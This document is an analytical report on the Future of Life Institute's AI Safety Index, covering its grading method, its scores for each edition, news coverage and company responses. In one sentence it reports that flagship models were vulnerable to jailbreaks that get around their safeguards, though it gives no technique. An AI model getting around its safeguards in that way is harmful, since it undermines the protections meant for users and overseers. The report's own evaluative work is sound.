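# Press coverage and company responses to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

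## What the index measures and how a grade is made

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A panel of outside experts reads a file of evidence on each company and grades its safety practices from A+ to F in six areas. The average of the six is the company's overall grade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which publishes the index, is a nonprofit that says it aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI, and it also campaigns on the subject. FLI released the first edition on 11 December 2024 and three more in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It openly wants to put pressure on the companies. According to FLI's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), competition often rewards profit over safety, and making safety practices visible and comparable creates "reputational pressure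 to meet higher standards".

### From evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated each step of the second edition, Summer 2025, in its full report, *AI Safety Index* (2025). It chose seven companies based on how well their best models performed on public benchmarks. That rule left out firms such as Safe Superintelligence, which wants to build AI at or above human level but had not released a leading model. FLI also chose 33 indicators, each a piece of evidence to collect on every company, such as whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. It looked for indicators that had enough public evidence and showed clear differences between companies, and it preferred those based on what a company has done over what it has promised.

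FLI collected evidence from 24 March to 24 June 2025. Most of it was public: research papers, policy documents, interviews and testimony by company leaders, press reports, other organisations' test results, and model cards, in which companies describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. To fill the gaps, FLI emailed the companies a 34-question survey on 28 May, due by 17 June. It covered matters on which companies publish little, including whistleblowing, testing by outsiders and the use of new models inside the company. Three of the seven companies replied, and FLI published their answers in full. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company earns some credit for taking part.

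All of this evidence went into grading sheets organized by indicator. The sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities is a table with a column for each company. In the row for biological and chemical weapons, the entry for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus lists more than ten evaluations and records a high level of detail. The entry for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick records minimal details and no quantitative results, and the entries for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI are "None". Beside the table, FLI explains why the indicator matters and notes that Chinese law requires public AI services to undergo a government-supervised security assessment.

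Six reviewers received the sheets and the survey answers on 24 June and had until 9 July to grade the companies. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain (one of the six groups of indicators) and can add a short written reason and advice to the company. Reviewers grade only the domains that fit their expertise, and FLI does not fix how much each indicator counts. For example, one reviewer of the companies' safety policies gave extra weight to how companies treat risks and who is in charge, reasoning that a good understanding of risk doesn't matter if nobody has the power to act on it. The sheets describe an absolute standard for the grades, so companies are not graded on a curve.

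FLI uses the US grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's score for each domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades. FLI's web page for the edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), defines the overall score as the "unweighted average across all six domains". Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the result however many indicators it holds, and a company that gains one grade point in a single domain gains about 0.17 overall. FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so the domain average is the most detailed score an outsider can check.

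### The six domains

Risk assessment concerns the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. Two of its six indicators are tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and how openly the company explains its efforts to draw those capabilities out. A third is human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether people can do more harm with the model than without it. The other three are whether independent experts review the company's own tests, whether they can test the model before its release, and whether the company pays people who report flaws.

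The current harms domain focuses on results rather than procedures. In Summer 2025, three of its eight indicators were scores on public benchmarks of safe behaviour (HELM Safety and HELM AIR, both from Stanford, and TrustLLM). Two more came from adversarial tests, in which attackers try to get a model to break its own rules. The UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan ran one, and Cisco ran the other. The domain also covers user privacy, the watermarking of AI-generated content, and protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards.

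The safety frameworks domain grades the published policy in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The four indicators come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such policies, and follow the usual steps of risk management: identifying risks, setting measurable thresholds for them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible for the process.

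The existential safety domain measures whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It too has four indicators: the company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Because research counts, a company without a plan can still score above zero. In the fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose grades of D+, D+ and D were based on their research and their support for outside researchers.

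In the Summer 2025 index, governance and accountability covered a company's legal structure, its lobbying on AI safety laws, and whistleblowing. Whistleblowing had three indicators, which were how public the policy was, how good it was, and whether employees could in practice raise concerns safely. Information sharing had six indicators. Two covered technical openness, meaning whether the company published its system prompts (the standing instructions that steer a deployed model) and a specification of how its models should behave. The other four were whether it reported to the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, answered FLI's survey, told governments about serious incidents, and spoke openly about extreme risks.

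### The grades in four editions

The table gives each company's overall grade with its score in brackets. The 2024 column comes from the first edition's summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Zhipu AI appears as Z.ai from Winter 2025 onwards.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
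| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
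| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

FLI has published two different indicator counts for Summer 2025. The full report lists 33 indicators by name, in groups of 6, 8, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The count is 34 in that edition's two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), and in the full report for Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where FLI writes that it kept 32 of 34. The correct count is 33, because the Winter report lists changes that replaced two indicators with one and added three more, which brings 33 to the Winter edition's total of 35. Starting from 34 would give 36. Someone may have confused the number of indicators with the number of survey questions, which was 34.

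### A worked example

Anthropic's domain letters in Winter 2025 were B, C+, C+, D, B- and A-. On the grade-point scale these are worth 3.0, 2.3, 2.3, 1.0, 2.7 and 3.7, and their average is exactly 2.50. The published score is 2.67. A reader who does this sum might suspect a mistake or a hidden weighting, but the unrounded domain scores in FLI's Winter 2025 report account for the whole gap:

(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) ÷ 6 = 16.04 ÷ 6 = 2.67

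FLI averages the numerical scores and assigns letters afterwards, rounding down. It calls the numbers on its scale "grade boundaries", and a company gets the highest letter whose boundary it has reached. Anthropic's 2.65 for safety frameworks is therefore a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). All 48 domain grades in the Winter edition fit this rule, as do the overall grades. Anthropic's overall score of 2.67 earned a C+ because it was 0.03 short of a B-.

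Because each letter grade has a minimum score, a very small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, which lowered its grade in the scorecard from C+ to C, although FLI left it as a C+ in the text of the later report. In Summer 2025, OpenAI got an F for existential safety with a score of 0.67, when 0.70 would have been a D-.

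Large changes in domain scores can leave the overall grade unchanged. Anthropic's overall score barely moved between Summer and Winter 2025, from 2.64 to 2.67, while its governance score fell from 3.7 to 2.82 and its risk assessment score rose from 2.5 to 3.18. Every company scores badly on existential safety, which lowers their overall scores. Without that domain, Anthropic's Winter average would have been 2.96, a B-.

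### What changed between editions

The grading scale has stayed the same since 2024. FLI prints the same boundaries in the reports or summaries of all four editions, and a score of 0.65 was an F for both Meta in 2024 and xAI in Summer 2026. The web pages for Winter 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and Summer 2026 can confuse readers because they shorten the scale to A, B, C, D and F, worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but still show grades with pluses and minuses.

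The evidence behind the grades has changed much more, especially between the first and second editions. FLI cut the indicators from 42 to 33, shortened the survey and focused it more narrowly on risk management. It also renamed "Existential Safety Strategy" to "Existential Safety" and replaced "Transparency & Communication" with "Information Sharing". Anthropic got a D+ in the old transparency domain and an A- in its replacement seven months later. The redesign probably accounts for some of that jump, and it may also account for some of the general rise in scores between those two editions.

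For Winter 2025 FLI kept most of the indicators in order to make comparison easier, but several of its changes still matter to anyone who follows a single domain over time:

- In current harms, FLI dropped the two adversarial tests because nobody could repeat them on the newest models. A set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, took their place.
- The indicator on lobbying moved from governance to information sharing. The Summer panel had given lobbying a good deal of weight, so a company's governance score could shift between the two editions without any change in its conduct.
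- Information sharing also gained three indicators on voluntary commitments: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a statement of October 2025, issued by FLI itself, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.
- FLI now required at least three reviewers' grades for a domain score.

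The Winter sheets also explained, domain by domain, how Chinese law and technical standards shape what Chinese companies do and disclose. FLI had acknowledged the previous summer that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might have lowered these companies' scores. DeepSeek's score then rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai's from 0.62 to 1.12. FLI kept the explanations in Summer 2026, but the two scores fell to 0.47 and 0.88, so the explanations may not account for the earlier rise.

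In Summer 2026 FLI added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and how the company responded, the other on military use of AI. It also began to require at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral, from France, entered the index in last place. Some domain tables, including those for risk assessment and existential safety, now show letter grades without the underlying scores, so readers cannot recalculate Anthropic's 2.66 as they could its earlier 2.67.

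## How news outlets reported the grades

FLI's full Winter 2025 report runs to more than 100 pages, and most news articles about it would fill one or two. What reporters chose to lead with changed from edition to edition. They could open with the ranking, the low marks across the industry, or remarks by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who gave several of them interviews.

### December 2024: first and last place

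TIME published *Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?* the day after the release. It reported all six overall grades, starting with Meta's F, which it contrasted with Meta's talk of a "responsible" approach. TIME then reported that every flagship model was vulnerable to "jailbreaks" (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and that the panel thought no company had an adequate strategy for controlling future AI that rivals human intelligence.

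Everyone TIME quoted about the index sat on its panel. The statements from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, also appear on the Future of Life Institute's page for the edition. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal told TIME that Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta could improve their poor risk assessment by adopting existing guidelines, a more practical comment that isn't on that page.

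IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' association, followed on 13 December with *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, reproduces the article's opening and notes that it also ran in the February print edition. The subtitle accurately described the grades as "mostly Ds and Fs", since 28 of the 36 domain grades were a D+ or lower. IEEE Spectrum said the index graded "risk assessment efforts and safety procedures", a better description than TIME's "safest". Explaining why the companies were graded, Tegmark told the magazine, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody."

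The consumer technology site Tom's Guide put the lowest grade in its headline, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The article printed the whole table of domain grades, which showed, for example, that Meta had beaten xAI on risk assessment. It also said that the flagship models had "the potential to be unsafe and break away from human control". The panel had criticized the companies' strategies for controlling future systems, but had made no such finding about the models of 2024.

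### July 2025: two reports on one day

FLI's press release for Summer 2025, Hardin's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (2025), had a headline about a change in the ranking, but most of its text was about failings across the industry. TIME, Semafor and the London business paper City AM all led with those failings and reported the index alongside ratings that SaferAI published the same day.

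In TIME, Perrigo (2025) gave SaferAI's percentages first (35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI) and quoted its founder, Siméon Campos, at some length before getting to FLI's letter grades. The two reports were only partly independent, since the index "includes safety framework grades" from SaferAI's report, according to Hardin's release. None of the three outlets mentioned the overlap, so readers could easily take the reports as independent confirmation of each other.

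The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* names The Guardian, The Economist, TIME, Semafor and Bloomberg among the outlets that covered this edition. The list doesn't show how much each outlet wrote. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) is three paragraphs long and came out six days after the release.

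One reviewer's criticism gained authority as news outlets repeated it. On the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page for the edition, a single unnamed reviewer says that no company has "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe. Semafor attributed those words to FLI. In City AM's *AI giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence*, Tegmark makes the same point in nearly the same words, with no mention of a reviewer. The headline's phrase "fundamentally unprepared" also comes from FLI's page.

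### December 2025: several stories from one report

The Winter 2025 edition drew the widest range of angles. Kachwala's Reuters story, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, gives no grades. It opens by grouping Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta as companies whose practices fall short, so its readers could not tell that Anthropic had scored 2.67 and Meta 1.10. The rest covers the lack of any robust strategy for controlling superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intellect), background on FLI, and the companies' comments.

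Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* concentrated on the domain with the lowest marks. "Flunk" fits the five companies that got an F for existential safety, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Ds. Axios also passed on two doubtful claims from FLI:

- It reported that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish no safety framework and therefore received failing marks in that category. FLI's Winter report has the same sentence, directly below a table that gives Z.ai a D-.
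- It described a "massive and widening gap" between the top three companies and the rest. FLI's press release, by Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had announced a growing divide. The distance between third and fourth place did grow, from 0.53 to 0.91 points. But the distance between the two groups' average scores shrank slightly, from 1.35 to 1.28, because the weaker companies improved more.

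Euronews gave the most detail on individual companies. Davies, in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, reported that Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators, which weakens their independence, and that only Z.ai lets them publish without censorship. Davies also wrote that "independent analysts who studied the report" had found no testable plan for keeping control of advanced AI. Those analysts were the review panel, which had studied the companies and produced the report's grades, so the sentence makes the panel's own finding look like outside confirmation.

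The Los Angeles Times treated the grades partly as local business news. *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025) reported all eight overall grades and identified the American companies by city. In the subheading, the highest marks went to "2 Bay Area companies".

Tech Brew and Fortune published the same article by Patrick Kulp on 5 December under very different headlines. Tech Brew ran the original as *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). Fortune republished it as *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025), under a headline stating that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential ...". Existential safety is one of the index's six domains, and Z.ai and Alibaba also got an F in it. The article itself makes both points clear by listing several of the categories and reporting Ds and Fs "across the board"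 on existential safety.

### Which global standards?

Kachwala attributed the words "far short of emerging global standards" in the article's first sentence to the index, but they come from Cumming's press release. The Future of Life Institute's full report makes the point more mildly and specifically, placing the companies "below the bar set by emerging standards" and giving the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an example.

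The Reuters headline dropped "emerging" and spread further than the article itself. BNN Bloomberg (2025) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reprinted the story under the same title. The Jerusalem Post changed it slightly, to *Study warns top AI firms fall short of global safety standards*. Other outlets wrote their own versions, including The Hans India's *Global AI Leaders Fail to Meet Key Safety Standards, New Report Warns* and Greenberg's *World's Leading AI Firms Falling Behind Global Safety Standards* at the technology site DIGIT.

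FLI was referring mainly to the EU code, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The report also mentions the G7's reporting scheme, the testing methods of national AI safety institutes, and the California law SB 53. None of these is a global standard in the ordinary sense. FLI said the companies lacked basics such as independent oversight, measurable risk thresholds, and clear rules on when a safeguard must take effect.

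However, nobody tested the companies for compliance. A panel of reviewers judged them, with the EU code as one of several reference points. FLI showed the reviewers which of the code's commitments were relevant to each domain, but only as background, and the report states that this material did not "function as an official rubric". A headline that companies "fail to meet global standards" makes the panel's judgement sound like the result of a compliance test, and Kachwala and Davies both used the phrase about standards without naming any.

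### Restaurants and sandwiches

Several news outlets quoted FLI representatives comparing AI regulation with food regulation. In July 2025, FLI's newsletter quoted Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, telling Fast Company that AI companies "face less regulation than your neighborhood sandwich shop". Tegmark compared them with restaurants in the December press release, and Kachwala used that quotation. In interviews, Tegmark told Euronews that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches" in the United States, and told Tech Brew that a new sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspector to check the kitchen for rats, while a company releasing superintelligence needs no approval from anyone.

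The longer version contains the actual argument, which is about permission before a product goes on sale. Euronews put the short version in a headline ending with the word "study", which implied that the panel had compared AI law with food law, but none of the index's 35 indicators measures how strictly governments regulate AI. Tegmark also overstated the point at times. He told the Los Angeles Times that the industry is "completely unregulated", although California had recently passed a law requiring AI companies to disclose safety information, according to Fortune's version of Kulp's article.

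### Company grades as verdicts on products

Two British outlets went further and turned the grades into warnings about particular products. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* never identifies a most harmful AI, and the quoted words do not appear in the article. It covers the overall grades and the existential safety domain. Readers would probably assume the most harmful AI was Alibaba Cloud's, since the company ranked last overall, although xAI scored lowest in the current harms domain. That domain mixes benchmark scores with privacy and watermarking, so even it is a poor guide to which chatbot does the most harm.

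International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* singled out the main product of OpenAI, which ranked second. Only four of the 35 indicators in that edition of the index were scores from tests of how models behave. Many of the others covered matters such as whistleblowing and published policies, from which a user can learn little about whether a given chatbot is safe.

The same article called the index a "safety audit". Auditors check a company's claims, but FLI acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The article also cited "a recent academic-style assessment", which it did not name, in which companies met between 8% and 35% of the criteria. Those figures are not part of the index. They may come from SaferAI, which uses the same four categories as the assessment and gave Anthropic 35% in July.

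The trade publication eWeek correctly told corporate buyers in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. It recommended that buyers use the index to compare how vendors govern themselves and also ask for current test results.

### Evidence and outside voices

The table covers eleven articles from 2024 and 2025. The last column leaves out FLI, its panel and the graded companies.

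| Article | Source of the evidence | Outside voice on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, December 2024 | Not explained | None on the index |
| Tom's Guide, December 2024 | Not explained | None |
| TIME, July 2025 | Public material and company submissions | SaferAI's founder, on its own ratings |
| Semafor, July 2025 | Not explained | SaferAI's report |
| City AM, July 2025 | Not explained | SaferAI's report |
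| Kachwala (Reuters), December 2025 | Not explained | None quoted |
| Axios, December 2025 | Survey only | None on the index |
| Davies (Euronews), December 2025 | Not explained | None |
| Tech Brew, December 2025 | Public material and survey | None |
| The Independent, December 2025 | Not explained | None |
| International Business Times UK, December 2025 | Not explained | Unnamed critics and experts |

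Only two of the eleven told readers that the grades rest on public documents plus whatever the companies chose to add. A low grade can therefore reflect poor safety work or just poor disclosure, and FLI admits it often cannot tell which. No article in the table quotes a named outsider assessing the index. Campos came closest, but he was presenting his own organisation's ratings.

None of the eleven explained that Chinese companies work under different rules, although FLI had included a paragraph on this in Hardin's release. The Winter report also credits China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting with giving Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. Davies mentioned only that Alibaba had contributed to national watermarking standards. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. This was true of DeepSeek and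 Alibaba, but Z.ai finished ahead of Meta.

### July 2026: weakened pledges

With the Summer 2026 edition, the companies' broken promises became the main story for some outlets. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* opened with the finding that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, then gave the ranking. The public radio programme Here & Now took the same approach in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The news agency AFP combined the two angles in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The version carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA opens by reporting that Anthropic ranked first and that the industry is failing to combat "existential" threats.

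Reuters and Axios had already led with industry-wide failings in December 2025. The reviewers' new finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. eWeek added that some of the newer policies make a company's action depend on what its competitors do. Readers can check such claims, unlike a letter grade, by comparing the old and new policies.

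Axios also explained more about the index than it had in December. It gave the number of reviewers and indicators, described the public evidence and the survey, and noted that FLI and several panellists have long warned about advanced AI. It also quoted an outsider, UN secretary-general António Guterres, though he was speaking about AI in general at a conference in Geneva. The overall grades alone would hardly have led reporters to the story about pledges, because Anthropic's score had only fallen from 2.67 to 2.66 and Meta's had risen.

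## What the companies said and did

FLI hopes that publishing grades will lead companies to change. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum in December 2024 that the index should affect AI companies the way university rankings affect universities, and that it should strengthen the companies' internal safety teams. Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the first panel, said in a statement to TIME that such efforts can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches".

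If they are right, the effect should go beyond press statements, with companies disclosing more, following some of the panel's advice and giving their safety staff more power.

### Replies to reporters

The first edition drew almost no public response. Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not answer TIME's requests for comment, and the magazine could not reach Zhipu AI. IEEE Spectrum got one reply, from Google DeepMind, which said its approach to safety "extends beyond what's captured" by the index.

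Google DeepMind made nearly the same objection in July 2025. A spokesperson told TIME that "these recent reports" left out some of the company's safety work and some industry benchmarks, and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". The company was evidently answering both the index and SaferAI's ratings, since the spokesperson referred to reports in the plural and City AM used the same words in an article mainly about the index. TIME's readers could take the statement as a reply to SaferAI alone, because it appeared in a passage about SaferAI's ratings, just after SaferAI's founder had called the release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

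The objection has some merit. FLI admits, for example, that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. However, Google DeepMind did not name any project or benchmark that FLI had missed. It also had not answered FLI's survey, which closed a month earlier and would have let it supply the missing information.

In December 2025 more companies replied. Kachwala's Reuters story quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind describing their safety work. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated response. Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not respond.

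Davies printed longer versions of the two substantive statements alongside the panel's criticisms, which makes the companies' omissions easier to see. The panel had faulted OpenAI for ambiguous safety thresholds, lobbying against state AI safety laws, and too little independent oversight. OpenAI said that it tests its models "both internally and with independent experts", which is relevant to the third criticism, but it did not address the other two. Google DeepMind said that its safety framework contains "specific protocols" for severe risks. It did not respond to the point that it pays its outside evaluators.

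In these replies, no company contested a particular grade, score or piece of evidence. Google DeepMind came closest by complaining twice about completeness, but it dropped that complaint in December, with the first edition for which it had answered the survey. In July 2026 Mistral objected to the index's method, specifically its treatment of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify).

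What a company tells reporters is a poor guide to how it treats the index. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" weeks after filling in FLI's survey. Z.ai has answered every survey, but none of these articles includes a comment from it. Anthropic has ranked first in all four editions but did not comment to TIME in 2024 or to Reuters in 2025, perhaps because it did not want to draw attention to a grade of C or C+.

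### Answers to FLI's survey

The survey gives a fuller record than the press statements. The table shows which companies completed it for each edition.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Links only | No | No | Yes |
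| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |
| Completed | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The first survey had 85 questions, on subjects from cybersecurity to plans for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute reproduced the companies' responses in its full 2024 report. Meta emailed five links to published material. Anthropic sent a longer list. Google DeepMind arranged its links under headings based on the survey and added interviews with two of its founders. OpenAI declined to share anything.

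The two companies that filled in the survey had some of the weakest safety practices, and xAI was frank about its own, giving the panel details it would not have found in any published policy. xAI reported having no cybersecurity experts in February 2024. When asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models, it answered "Not E's style", presumably a reference to Elon Musk. A respondent named Dan wrote that, in place of an audit team, he would "look around and go to various random meetings".

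Zhipu AI was more guarded. It reported having 50 cybersecurity experts and described its content controls in some detail. But it answered "Not convenient to disclose" to several questions, including those on its board's powers and on when it would restrict access to a model. A "Yes" in the table therefore means only that a company returned the survey.

Cumming's December 2025 press release for FLI announced that "five leading companies participated in the scorecard's survey for the first time", which could wrongly suggest that all five were new. The number of respondents had reached five for the first time, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were newcomers. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had answered the previous survey, and xAI and Z.ai had also answered the one before that. The release also listed all eight graded companies as "participating", although Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not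 returned the survey.

Tegmark treats participation as evidence that the index works. In December 2025 he told Kulp that the industry was taking the index more seriously and that four of the five American companies were now responding. In July 2026 he told Axios that more than half the companies had taken part, compared with little or no interest at the start, and said this "shows that they care."

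Among the six companies that FLI has graded from the beginning, the number that answered rose from two in 2024 to three in Summer 2025 and five in Winter 2025, and has not risen since. Meta started answering in 2026 and xAI stopped, so the number of American respondents stayed at four, while the share of all graded companies that answered fell from 63% to 56%. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which entered the index later, have never answered.

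Meta completed the survey after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised it to in the Winter 2025 report, which is the strongest evidence here of FLI's influence. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got the same advice and did not follow it. FLI had also made participation easier by cutting the survey from 85 questions to 34, and companies earn credit in the index for answering.

Participation probably shows that several companies care how they look in the index. Tegmark's theory depends on that, but it also depends on companies becoming safer, and a completed survey is weak evidence that they have. FLI does not always distinguish the two. The Winter report lists completing FLI's own survey as the first item of progress for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

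### The whistleblowing example

Tegmark's most specific claim about the index's influence concerns Google. According to Kulp, he said companies had made some improvements over time and gave Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example.

The order of events is consistent with Tegmark's account. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and it advised Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI to do the same. By December, according to FLI's next report, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to release a public version soon. FLI published the evidence for these findings in the report's appendices, so the evidence that companies became more open does not rest on Tegmark's word alone. The explanation of what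 caused the change depends more on his word.

Sharing details is also less than FLI had asked for. Sixteen of the 34 survey questions are about whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind answered them for the first time that autumn, so some of the new openness may just be its survey answers. If so, FLI deserves credit for getting the company to disclose information, but describing an existing policy to a nonprofit does not make employees safer.

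On 30 July 2025, about two weeks after the Summer grades came out, a coalition of more than 30 organisations and experts also called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative led the campaign, and the Future of Life Institute was a member, according to the institute's newsletter. The two efforts were so close together that the timing doesn't show which of them influenced Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or whether either did.

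OpenAI's case is better evidence that bad publicity can change a company's behaviour, but the publicity did not come from the index. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI published its policy only after media reports had revealed its very restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit criticism of the company. Those reports exposed one specific practice that OpenAI could change, whereas a low governance grade combines several indicators, which makes it less obvious what a company should fix.

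In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute calls the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy "reasonable" but says that the company undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A company may raise its grade by publishing a better policy without making it easier for employees to report dangers.

### What became of the panel's advice

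The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 report suggested ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Companies working to raise their grades would be most likely to make these changes, so checking whether they did provides a broader test. The table compares some of the main suggestions with what FLI found in the next two editions.

| Advice in July 2025 | What followed |
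|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind: publish the full whistleblowing policy | Both had shared details by December 2025, and Anthropic promised a public version |
| xAI: strengthen its draft safety framework | It had published a final version by December 2025, with numerical thresholds but narrow coverage of risks |
| Zhipu AI: publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul | No published framework by July 2026 |
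| DeepSeek: develop and publish a safety framework | No published framework by July 2026 |
| All companies: publish a first concrete plan for controlling human-level AI | No plan that the panel found credible by July 2026 |

Most of the changes came from the American companies and involved publishing or sharing documents, and the index is only one possible cause. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2024 that a safety framework was coming. It and the five other companies in that year's edition had also publicly promised frameworks by signing the commitments made at the Seoul summit. By 2026 the companies also had a legal reason. FLI itself links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU.

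More demanding advice has had little visible effect. In Winter 2025 FLI told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to set measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and in Summer 2026 it repeated that advice to all three. It had also asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state AI safety laws. Seven months later it was still urging both companies to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

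Anthropic stopped some practices that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had praised. In July 2025, FLI singled out the company for running the only trial with human participants on whether its model could help people make biological weapons, and for not training on its users' data. By December, FLI reported, Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of risk assessment and had begun to train on user conversations by default. Its risk assessment grade still rose from C+ to B.

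Tegmark's hope for the internal safety teams is harder to check from outside. He told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but the article names no company or decision. The published evidence is discouraging. In the 2024 survey, xAI said it did not yet have a safety team but was starting interviews. In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful one. The Institute also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. A safety team could still have gained influence in ways outsiders cannot see, such as a larger budget.

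### Promises to pause

The weakened pledges that some of the July 2026 coverage led with are the most serious evidence against the theory. While the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from their promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic made the change in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and FLI advised the company to reverse it.

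A company that looked only at its letter grade would have seen little or no penalty for abandoning one of its strongest promises. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Anthropic's rise may be tiny, since its previous score was only 0.05 short of a B-, and reviewers also had fuller frameworks to assess.

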